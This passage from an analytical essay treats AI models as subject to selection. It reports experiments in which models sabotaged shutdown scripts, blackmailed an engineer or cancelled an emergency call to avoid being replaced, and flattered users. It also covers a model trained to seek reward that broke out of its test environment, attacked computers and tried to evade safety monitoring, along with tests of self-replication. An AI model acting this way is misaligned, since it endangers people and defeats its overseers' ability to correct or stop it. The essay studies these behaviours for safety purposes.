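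El and Zou describe the result as a trade-off in which models succeed by becoming less honest. The table only partly fits this description. Qwen misrepresented products more often and gained almost no sales, while Llama attracted more attention on social media with less disinformation. A simpler interpretation is that the training signal did not depend on whether claims were true. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so a false claim could win a sale but could never lead to a refund, a bad review or a fine. Training then let the models drift towards whatever sounded persuasive, which was usually a little less accurate. On this interpretation, the signal was unrelated to people's interests rather than opposed to them, and one that included the later consequences of deception might have had a different effect.

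### Training on approval

Developers also train ordinary assistants on human preferences. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that assistants often gave appealing but inaccurate answers, and that human feedback probably contributed.

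A small preference for flattery is enough to cause a large change. Suppose raters prefer the more flattering of two answers in 60 per cent of comparisons. A scoring network fitted to those choices in the usual way gives the flattering answer a score that is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. Developers then train the model to raise its score, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. At the best balance between the two, training has multiplied the odds of a flattering answer by

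e^(0.41 / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. If the original model flattered users half the time, the trained one does so 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, but 98 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. A mild taste among raters can become an almost constant habit in the model.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used controlled experiments to measure how sycophantic models affect users. Participants received advice about a conflict with another person from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those advised by the sycophantic model were less willing to try to repair the conflict. That model mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect. Yet participants trusted it more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects were not confined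 to vulnerable people or to those unfamiliar with technology.

This resembles the second case in the calculation with the Price equation, where the variants that spread fastest brought the least benefit. A developer who trained a model on these participants' ratings, or kept whichever model they returned to, would get a model that gave more of the advice that made participants less willing to make peace. However, the experiments measured intentions rather than actions, and some conflicts may not be worth repairing. The results are good evidence that users can approve of answers that go against their interests, but they do not show how often this happens across everything people ask.

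### What models do when told they will be shut down

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. When the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* adds that two other OpenAI models also interfered, codex-mini in 12 runs and o4-mini in 1, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models in that test always complied.

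The fall from 79 runs to 7 suggests that this behaviour is not much like an animal's fear of death, which a request would not reduce. A team at Google DeepMind investigated further with its own version of the test, in which the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would prevent it from finishing. The team ran each of the following conditions 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

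| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| The next request will cause a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model so that a newer one can replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers (original instructions) | 100% |

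In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate therefore does not mean it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. In many of them, it tried to save its work or submit its answers early.

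### Explanations of shutdown resistance

One explanation is that training has taught models to finish tasks, as in the earlier example of a model that scored only when it ignored a message to stop. If so, resistance should disappear once the work is done, as it did in the last condition.

Google DeepMind's explanation emphasises unclear instructions. The user asked the model for answers and also asked it to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from giving them, without saying which mattered more. Stating which request took priority removed the resistance, as this explanation predicts. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that has learned to finish tasks will tend to resolve unclear instructions in favour of finishing.

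Palisade's later tests fit less well. Its researchers told models in capital letters that they must allow the shutdown and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that such wording mostly reduced resistance but did not end it, and that Palisade thought neither survival behaviour nor ambiguity could fully explain the results. Grok 4's results were the strangest. According to News Ghana, it resisted in 92.6 per cent of runs at first and in 72 per cent when explicitly told to comply, but in 97 per cent when the same command was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that models are supposed to give the most weight. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and found it less effective than the wording DeepMind had used. Small changes of wording evidently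 matter a lot, but nobody has explained why Grok 4 became less obedient when the command was moved to the system prompt.

TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade told them they would never run again, which is the main evidence for a survival drive. But a permanent shutdown also prevents a model from finishing the task later, so a model whose only goal was the task would have the same reason to resist. Google DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace the model had no effect. This is evidence against a strong drive, but weaker evidence against a slight one, because the threat accompanied clear instructions that already produced full compliance. A better test would keep the instructions unclear and tell the model that another system will finish its work. Resistance should then fall if the model's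 only goal is to complete the task, and stay the same if it comes from a drive to keep running.

Models might also be imitating people, or the rebellious machines in people's stories. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) proposes that an assistant is something like a character in an AI-generated story. Such a character could resist shutdown because characters of its kind usually do. Altering the instructions cannot test this idea, since the model has been trained on the same stories whichever version it receives. Researchers would have to change the training text. Anthropic did something similar for another fault, gaming a score, in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). The documents discussed the fault without demonstrating it, but they still affected the model's conduct. This result makes imitation a plausible cause of shutdown resistance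 too, although it does not show that stories caused the behaviour in Palisade's tests.

The comments on Google DeepMind's post returned to the instrumental argument that staying on is useful for almost any goal. One commenter thought the models had followed this same reasoning and had only given more weight to explicit instructions once these were clear. On this view, developers can suppress each unwanted step with another instruction, but they cannot foresee every such step, and longer tasks will strengthen the reasoning behind them. A member of the team distinguished reasoning about one task ("a shutdown will stop me finishing this") from a general tendency, produced by training, to stay in operation, and thought the first was enough to explain the results. The commenter replied that reasoning about one task could grow into the general tendency if a model noticed how many tasks a shutdown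 would interrupt. The experiments covered only one kind of task, so they fit both accounts.

Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports a more basic objection from Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and nobody thinks it wants to live. Marshall adds that natural selection is a historical process, not an instruction to an individual rabbit to stay alive. Like Heylighen, he contrasts a running program with a living body, which has to keep rebuilding itself. He argues that even if AI systems went through comparable selection, we would not know from this what continued operation means for any one of them. For safety, however, it mainly matters whether AI systems resist being shut down, which they could do without being alive in Marshall's sense.

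### Self-preservation without a task

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different test, which avoids the conflict with an unfinished task. A model must recommend whether a newer system should replace an older one. It gets the same performance figures twice, first in the role of the older system, which faces removal, and then in the role of the proposed replacement. Suppose the older system scores 80 and the newer one 81. Any good reason to keep the older one, such as the cost of switching, applies in both roles. If the model recommends keeping the older system only when it plays that system, this counts as a reversal. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases with a reversal.

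The bias was strongest when the newer system was less than 2 per cent better. Models playing the older system invented risks that nobody had mentioned, such as difficulties in integrating the replacement, but dismissed the same risks when playing the newer system. The design rules out task completion and a general preference for the familiar as explanations. The models could still have been acting, because the newer system's role involves arguing for its own installation, and a model may say what a person in either position would say. A third version, in which the model advises on the two systems but plays neither, would provide a useful comparison.

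In other tests, a model could stay in operation by harming a person. In one, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it, along with evidence that the engineer was having an affair. News Ghana reports that Claude threatened to reveal the affair in about 84 per cent of runs. In another, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency call. On average, the models cancelled it about 60 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so in 94 per cent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 consistently accepted replacement.

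These are the clearest cases in which models put their own continuation, or something that required it, ahead of a person's life. However, researchers built the scenarios to be extreme, and the models resorted to blackmail when they had no gentler way to avoid being replaced. The percentages therefore show what models can do under pressure in an invented scenario, but are a poor guide to how often they would do it in real use. Even so, learning from human text and being trained to be helpful had not given most of these models a reliable rule against letting somebody die.

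### A model trained to seek reward

Hubinger and colleagues' red-door mazes were imaginary, but OpenAI describes a real agent that made the same kind of mistake. Its training rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A language model can make a subtler mistake, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking, by pursuing whatever its grader rewards instead of what its developers intended.

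Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which the company encouraged this fault on purpose. It trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 of its own training environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. All 80 allowed cheating. In some, an earlier model had scored well during training without doing the task, and in the rest reviewers had found a way to do so.

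The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm for them. In simulations based partly on real incidents from the summer of 2026, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' computers. It also tampered with its own reward, gave a grader advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy it, and repeatedly tried to get round its safety monitoring. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

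The comparison with the earlier version makes this good evidence about cause. The 80 environments rewarded scoring well by any available means, and the model carried this over to situations where the means were dangerous, although no environment had rewarded attacks on strangers. People suffered in the simulations because they were in the way of a high score, much as the chickens went lame because they had to grow fast. However, the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic also warns that cheating in training is not the only source of misbehaviour.

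Milder versions occur by accident. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on another model, Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was piling up disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Even a reward explicitly meant to encourage a good trait can produce an imitation of it. In a later check, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its training mix for various faults.

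What a model learns from cheating in training depends on its instructions as well as its reward. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave a model hints about gaming its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that learning to cheat led to deception and sabotage, and that strict prohibitions made this worse. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Anthropic instead trained a model on examples of cheating with instructions that asked for it, and the model did not learn to cheat. A plausible explanation is that cheating against orders teaches a model to disobey, while cheating on request teaches it to follow instructions. Two models rewarded for the same behaviour can therefore learn different habits, which limits how much anyone can predict from the training signal alone.

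### Training that produces wanted conduct

A careful training signal should be able to improve a model, just as a careless one can make it worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, privacy violations and gaming a proxy. The models to be corrected were small, with about 2 to 7 billion weights. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, with five agents working on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared the results.

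Each fault had three to five public tests, and a method's score depended on how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

fraction closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model is honest in 60 per cent of cases before training and in 90 per cent afterwards, it has closed 30 of the missing 40 points, a fraction of 0.75. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests. With fractions of 0.75, 0.5 and 0, the ordinary mean is 0.42 but the geometric mean is 0, so a method could not succeed by neglecting one of the tests. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. The agents never saw the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code for forbidden shortcuts.

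For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test that the agents did not know about. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the corrected models did better than the originals on almost every fault. When the agents optimised only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This agrees with Ofria's programs and Eicher's simulation, which showed that a single fixed test selects for passing that test. It also suggests that a varied set of tests is a large part of the remedy.

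Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on each. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. The paper acknowledges that the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. For the question of what training can instil, the methods' success on unfamiliar tests matters more than who invented them.

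Other results support the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and susceptibility to certain manipulative requests. Anthropic found that adding training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing. Anthropic measured this on a test it had kept out of training.

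These studies are evidence that training can deliberately shape a model's conduct. They do not show that the corrected models care about people, and it is hard to see how a test of behaviour could. Their success also depended on knowing the fault in advance and having good ways to measure it. The corrections were the last step in training, so it is unclear how well they would hold up if a company then trained the same model to win customers.

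### What the experiments leave open about human survival

Most of these experiments measure how one model behaves in one short episode, but human survival would depend on what many systems do over years, what resources they control and how people respond. In Lo and Zhao's model, the crucial quantities were the harm that self-directed AI activity does to the size of the human population and how exposed people are to that activity. No experiment described here estimates either. A false claim about a watch case harms a customer but doesn't affect the size of the population, and the trapped executive was fictional.

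The rates are also hard to apply to ordinary use. Anthropic cautions that its searches for misconduct deliberately look for striking failures, often with details tailored to particular models, so a high rate may partly reflect how hard the researchers searched. Even if a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could be as high as 0.3 per cent, and a slightly different situation could produce a very different rate.

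Models may also recognise a test. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply. Among the failed runs in which it had been told in advance to comply, the figure was 89 per cent. Such a model might have behaved better in a real shutdown, with no puzzle to solve. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would do worse in real use. Anthropic describes building tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

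These models also did not have to compete for the means to run. Researchers started each one, gave it computing power and decided when to stop, so every experiment was a small-scale breeder setting. The results can show which tendencies training supplies for later selection to act on, and some are dangerous. How common these tendencies become depends on which models developers and users choose to keep.

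## What developers and users keep and discard in practice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a language model that also handles images and speech, in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In between, the company withdrew one version within days, later removed the whole model, and restored it after users protested. The reasons differed each time, and much is known about them from the company's own accounts and later reporting.

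### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones into a candidate model. Automatic tests measured its skills and safety, and experts chatted with it in what staff called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave it to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

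For its April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. To see how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose the main signal subtracts 0.5 from the reward for a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.8. If the main signal has 70 per cent of the weight, flattery changes the reward by 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.11, so training discourages it. If that weight falls to 50 per cent and the scores stay the same, the change is +0.15, so training encourages flattery.

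The candidate did well in the automatic tests, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked it, while some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting, adds that users returned to this version more often than to the others, and that return rates had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions.

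The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Facebook, by comparison, took years to stop maximising clicks.

The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs-up reward because both measured whether users liked the answers at the time. If people enjoy flattery, a model can learn to flatter from the reward and then do well in the test for the same reason. The experts' impressions were a more independent measure, but the company overruled them. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over behavioural faults even when the A/B results looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better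 proxy than a thumbs-up, although someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may remain satisfied with it for a long time.

### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period, and old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for paying customers and said the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him as calling the sudden removal of models that people relied on in their work "a mistake".

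*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 per cent did both. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts from a longer period and found similar attachment, along with complaints that the replacement was inadequate. Emotional dependence therefore does not explain the whole protest.

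The posts can't show how many users wanted GPT-4o back, because both samples included only people who had used the protest's hashtag. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the model's return to feedback from "a subset" of its paying users, who wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Lai and Wu both refer to the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished between customers who leave a company (exit) and those who stay and complain (voice). People usually think of market selection as exit, in which every lost customer counts. Voice gives more weight to people with strong feelings, so a model that a few people love can outlast one that many people mildly prefer.

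*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. GPT-4o's manner seems to have helped keep it in service without any planning by the model, much as floppy ears help keep cocker spaniels common. But OpenAI might also have brought back a model with no emotional appeal if enough customers had relied on it for their work.

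### The retirement of February 2026

After the protest, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available but changed how people could use it. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could pass sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, GPT-4o was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month and selected it from a submenu for each new chat.

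In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had improved in the ways its admirers wanted. According to To Vima, OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model because the company had found it hard to contain its potential for harm. By then, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, describes the retirement as a response to those harms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits, so it is uncertain how much they influenced the decision.

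The 0.1 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. To Vima estimates that it could represent hundreds of thousands of people, and it reflects OpenAI's decisions as well as users' preferences. GPT-4o was the default model for 451 days by Wu's count, and most people use whatever appears when they open a program. Low usage is weak evidence that people dislike a model once the company has moved it to a submenu behind a paywall.

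Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time OpenAI did not give way. Users could not run GPT-4o themselves because OpenAI had never published its weights. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers can still reach the model through the company's programming interface. Wu adds that OpenAI removed the regularly updated version from that interface four days after the retirement, and that the latest fixed version available dates from November 2024.

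Some of the traits users liked in GPT-4o outlasted it. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which also let people adjust how warm the model is. Engineers can pass a trait to a successor by imitating it, even if the model that made it popular is no longer in the product.

### Personas that persuaded users to spread them

In spring 2025, some Reddit users began posting manifestos and prompts that their chatbots had largely written. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) described a common pattern in which the chatbot took on a persona that claimed to be self-aware and talked a great deal about spirals. The user announced this "awakening" online and often then published "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some users also shared "spores", which describe one persona in enough detail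 for it to continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez traced nearly all the cases to ChatGPT, and probably to GPT-4o.

If seeds spread because people find them persuasive and copy them, their spread is closer to an ecosystem setting than anything in GPT-4o's official history. Seeds vary, people copy some more than others, and a copy can have the same effect as the original. When Lopez tried a few, about half produced a persona of the expected kind, even with GPT-5.

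Personas can sustain themselves without new cases from elsewhere only if each one leads to at least one more on average. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that personas began a project in about 30 per cent of cases. Suppose that every project spreads a seed, that five people try each seed, and that half of those attempts produce a new persona. Each persona then leads to 0.3 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.75 new ones, and the personas die out. If ten people try each seed, the result is 1.5 and the personas multiply. The number of people who tried each seed is unknown, the basis of the 30 per cent figure is unclear, and not all projects involved seeds.

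The evidence that personas spread in this way is weak. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of Reddit accounts, or possibly thousands, without a systematic count or a comparison group. Her search would have missed people who don't discuss their chatbots publicly. She also observed that the main themes seemed to have arisen independently in most cases, since some users were upset to find others posting what they had thought were their own discoveries. If so, the personas were alike mainly because the same model produced them, and copied seeds explain only a minority of cases. The decline of the phenomenon after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August also fits this explanation.

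Lopez called many of the personas parasites because they encouraged false beliefs in their users, though she thought some cases were harmless and deliberate malice was unlikely. One commenter objected that the users may have acted out of misguided altruism, believing they were helping a conscious being in distress. Another replied that texts making such claims will spread whether or not the claims are true. Both could be right, since users may copy the texts because they believe them.

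*Persona Parasitology* applies biologists' knowledge of parasites to the phenomenon and argues that what spreads is a pattern of text, of which the persona is only a symptom, so a sincerely friendly persona could still belong to a harmful pattern. A persona that depends on a long private relationship does best if its user stays well enough to continue it, but a text that needs to be posted only once can spread even if the person who posts it then comes to harm. The essay predicts that distinct strains will appear, each suited to its own way of spreading, and says it will count against strong selection if the personas still look much alike in late 2026. It also notes that AI companies can change the environment in which the patterns spread, which no parasite's host can do so easily.

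### Safety decisions and competition in 2026

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer in their hacking test worked. This is more like the reward-seeking that Anthropic produced in experiments than like trying to survive or reproduce.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Later that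 month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions support Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeders, who do not breed from an animal that attacks people. Because of the model's conduct, OpenAI gave up a product that customers would presumably have bought. But shelving a release does not necessarily end a lineage. The company can still use the model's weights, data or training methods for a successor, and it may release the model later if it can correct the fault. OpenAI could also respond only to misconduct it had noticed.

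Anthropic's commitments moved in the other direction. Earlier versions of its safety policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, and according to Semafor and Transformer, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful ones. But if every company adopted the same rule and two were tied for the lead, neither would have to pause, even if both considered their safeguards inadequate.

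Hendrycks expected competition to exert this kind of pressure, but the pressure does not determine everything a company does. In August, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, although the pledge no longer existed. Both companies' pauses were voluntary, and the August ones were short, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if stopping meant falling far behind.

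### How close AI systems are to copying themselves

A company can stop training a model or withdraw it only while it controls the copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models on separate parts of the task of copying themselves. Success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute cautioned that these results did not show that a model could copy itself under real conditions.

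One reason for caution is that copying requires several steps to succeed in a row, so moderate progress on each step could produce a rapid rise in complete copies. If there are five independent steps and a model succeeds at each one 60 per cent of the time, it completes all five in 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, of attempts. At 90 per cent per step, the figure is 59 per cent. A model that can retry a failed step will do better.

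Other researchers have tested the whole sequence on computers with planted security flaws. The Slop News reports that a model had to break into a computer, install a working model there and start it, so that the new copy could attack the next computer. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. Live in the Future attributes the experiment to Palisade Research and gives a success rate of about 6 per cent for Anthropic's leading model a year earlier. Both accounts are second-hand, so the large increase is more reliable than the exact figures.

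In this experiment, Claude installed Qwen, a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than itself, because it had no access to its own weights. The copy then had to continue with Qwen's abilities, and one Qwen model succeeded in copying itself in only 33 per cent of attempts. This illustrates Harris's point that a program's own success is a poor guide to how its descendants will do.

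On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might soon be able to spread by themselves through poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security measures. Anthropic said that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they could copy themselves without human help by the end of 2026.

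The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran a small Google model called Gemma across 15 cheap Android television boxes. The boxes pooled their computing power, and the model was able to spread through a simplified test network. A population of models spread across devices like these would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, but Anthropic expected it to grow slowly. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the experiments did not show models spreading through commercial data centres.

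Some experts quoted in The Indian Express argued that models are too large to move around efficiently and could not obtain enough computing power to operate independently. Others accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration". The experiment with television boxes is partial evidence against the objection about computing power, at least for small models. It is weaker evidence about whether copies could survive on real networks, where owners restart, update and replace their devices. Anthropic itself described a future with many agents outside human control as "a prediction that goes beyond our experiments".

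Like most computer viruses, an AI worm could not evolve if all its copies were identical. But Anthropic thought a realistic worst case might involve a swarm of different models using different methods to spread. Selection could then act on their differences from the start, without any copying errors, and would favour the combinations of model and method that spread fastest and escaped removal.

### How far people still act as breeders

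Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still decide which versions of their most capable systems to keep and build on, much as breeders choose which animals to breed, but people have less control over other kinds of system.

| Kind of system | What determines success | Who can stop the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Models that a company runs on its own servers, such as GPT-4o | The company's decisions, often guided by users' reactions | The company |
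| Models with published weights, such as Qwen | The preferences of anyone who uses or modifies them | No single body; the owner of each computer can delete its copy |
| Prompts that spread personas | Whether people try them and pass them on | Forums can delete posts, and developers can change how models respond |
| AI worms, if they become practical | How well they spread and avoid removal | Device owners and network operators, if they notice |

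In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was bad for some users, because it had judged the version largely by how much people liked it. Complete control over copies of the model did not prevent this mistake. The case resembles Darwin's unconscious selection, in which owners changed their flocks without intending to.

None of the reasons OpenAI gave for keeping or retiring GPT-4o concerned human survival. Its reasons for pausing training and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra are more relevant to it, because people can more easily stop a system that stays within its authorised limits. But a company can apply that criterion only to models it still controls, and it cannot recall published weights if it later finds a fault. The models in Anthropic's household-device experiments included one that anyone can download.

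## Safeguards that act on selection

Several researchers have proposed safeguards that would change which kinds of AI model spread. The safeguards would do this by limiting who can copy AI systems, changing what leads a system to be copied more, or weakening the competition between developers. Correcting a fault in one model doesn't have this effect.

### Central control of copying

Müller and his co-authors put control of reproduction first. In HUN-REN's summary of their recommendations, this control must be "absolute and complete" and centralised in human hands. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a person would have to approve each deployment and each attempt by a system to host itself on a new machine. A variant could then no longer spread, as Tierra's parasites did, merely because it was good at spreading.

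The proposal targets copying rather than intelligence because even something as simple as the rabies virus can change the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

Müller and colleagues also propose treating model variants as genetic material. This covers adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. Both can carry a trait from one lineage to another. Open Forum compares this to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. A regulator who tracked only complete models would miss these transfers, so the proposal includes records of where adapters and merges came from.

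Robot researchers had similar ideas earlier. *Robot Evolution* proposes that evolving robots should reproduce only in one or a few centres, where people could count them, limit daily production, test them before release and stop the process with a kill switch. *Embodied artificial evolution* also calls for a kill switch wherever evolving machines or organisms live outside a secure laboratory, but warns that evolution may find solutions its designers did not foresee. Suppose one copy in 100,000 has lost the ability to respond to a stop command. If people use the command on a million copies, about ten will survive, and their descendants will probably ignore it too. Software has an advantage because a computer can check a program's digital signature and refuse to run any altered version, though this protects only the computers that make the check.

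The greatest weakness of central control is that software doesn't need a factory. People all over the world can already privately run and modify models with published weights, so absolute control is unrealistic. Controlling the most capable systems is more feasible because they need large data centres and few companies have their weights.

Even complete control of copying would not tell people what to copy, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

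### Objective tasks instead of human judgement

Harris proposes changing how AI systems earn computing power. If human evaluators allocate it, a system can gain more by deceiving them. Harris suggests allocating it based on performance on a well-defined computational task instead, such as a benchmark that a program scores.

In the earlier example, capability contributed 1.5 to fitness and deception 0.3, so deceptive systems multiplied by 1.8 per generation and honest ones by 1.5. If an automatic test measures only capability, both multiply by 1.5, and deceptive systems keep their existing share of the population. Removing them requires a way to detect them, which is why Müller and his co-authors propose routine tests for deception. If evaluators kept human judgement but caught and deleted a fraction q of the deceptive systems in each generation, those systems would multiply by 1.8 × (1 −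 q), which is less than 1.5 when q is above one sixth. However, q may fall over time, because the deceptive systems that remain are the ones that were hardest to detect.

Harris acknowledges that objective criteria would not prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. Replacing human evaluators with a program removes the reward for deceiving people, but systems may still cheat the program, as Ofria's copying programs and one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

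An objective task can be a poor proxy even when nobody cheats. A chicken's weight gain is easy to measure and hard to fake, yet selecting for it contributed to lameness. A developer could reward trading agents for profit, which the accounts record exactly, and get agents that make money at other people's expense. Including the losses of everyone affected in the score would be closer to Muir's selection of whole cages, but somebody would have to decide which losses count and how to measure them. The choice of task would then depend on human judgement again, although individual systems would have less opportunity to manipulate that judgement.

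### Rewards for systems that benefit people

Lo and Zhao's model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* implies that people should give extra resources to AI systems that help them and repair those systems first after a failure. This would give helpful lineages an advantage over their competitors.

The reward needed depends on how well people can tell which systems are helpful. If helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, the condition derived earlier requires a reward of 12.5 per cent when people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time. The required reward rises to 25 per cent when they are right 70 per cent of the time, and to 100 per cent when they are right only 55 per cent of the time. Spending money on better checking can therefore considerably reduce the reward needed.

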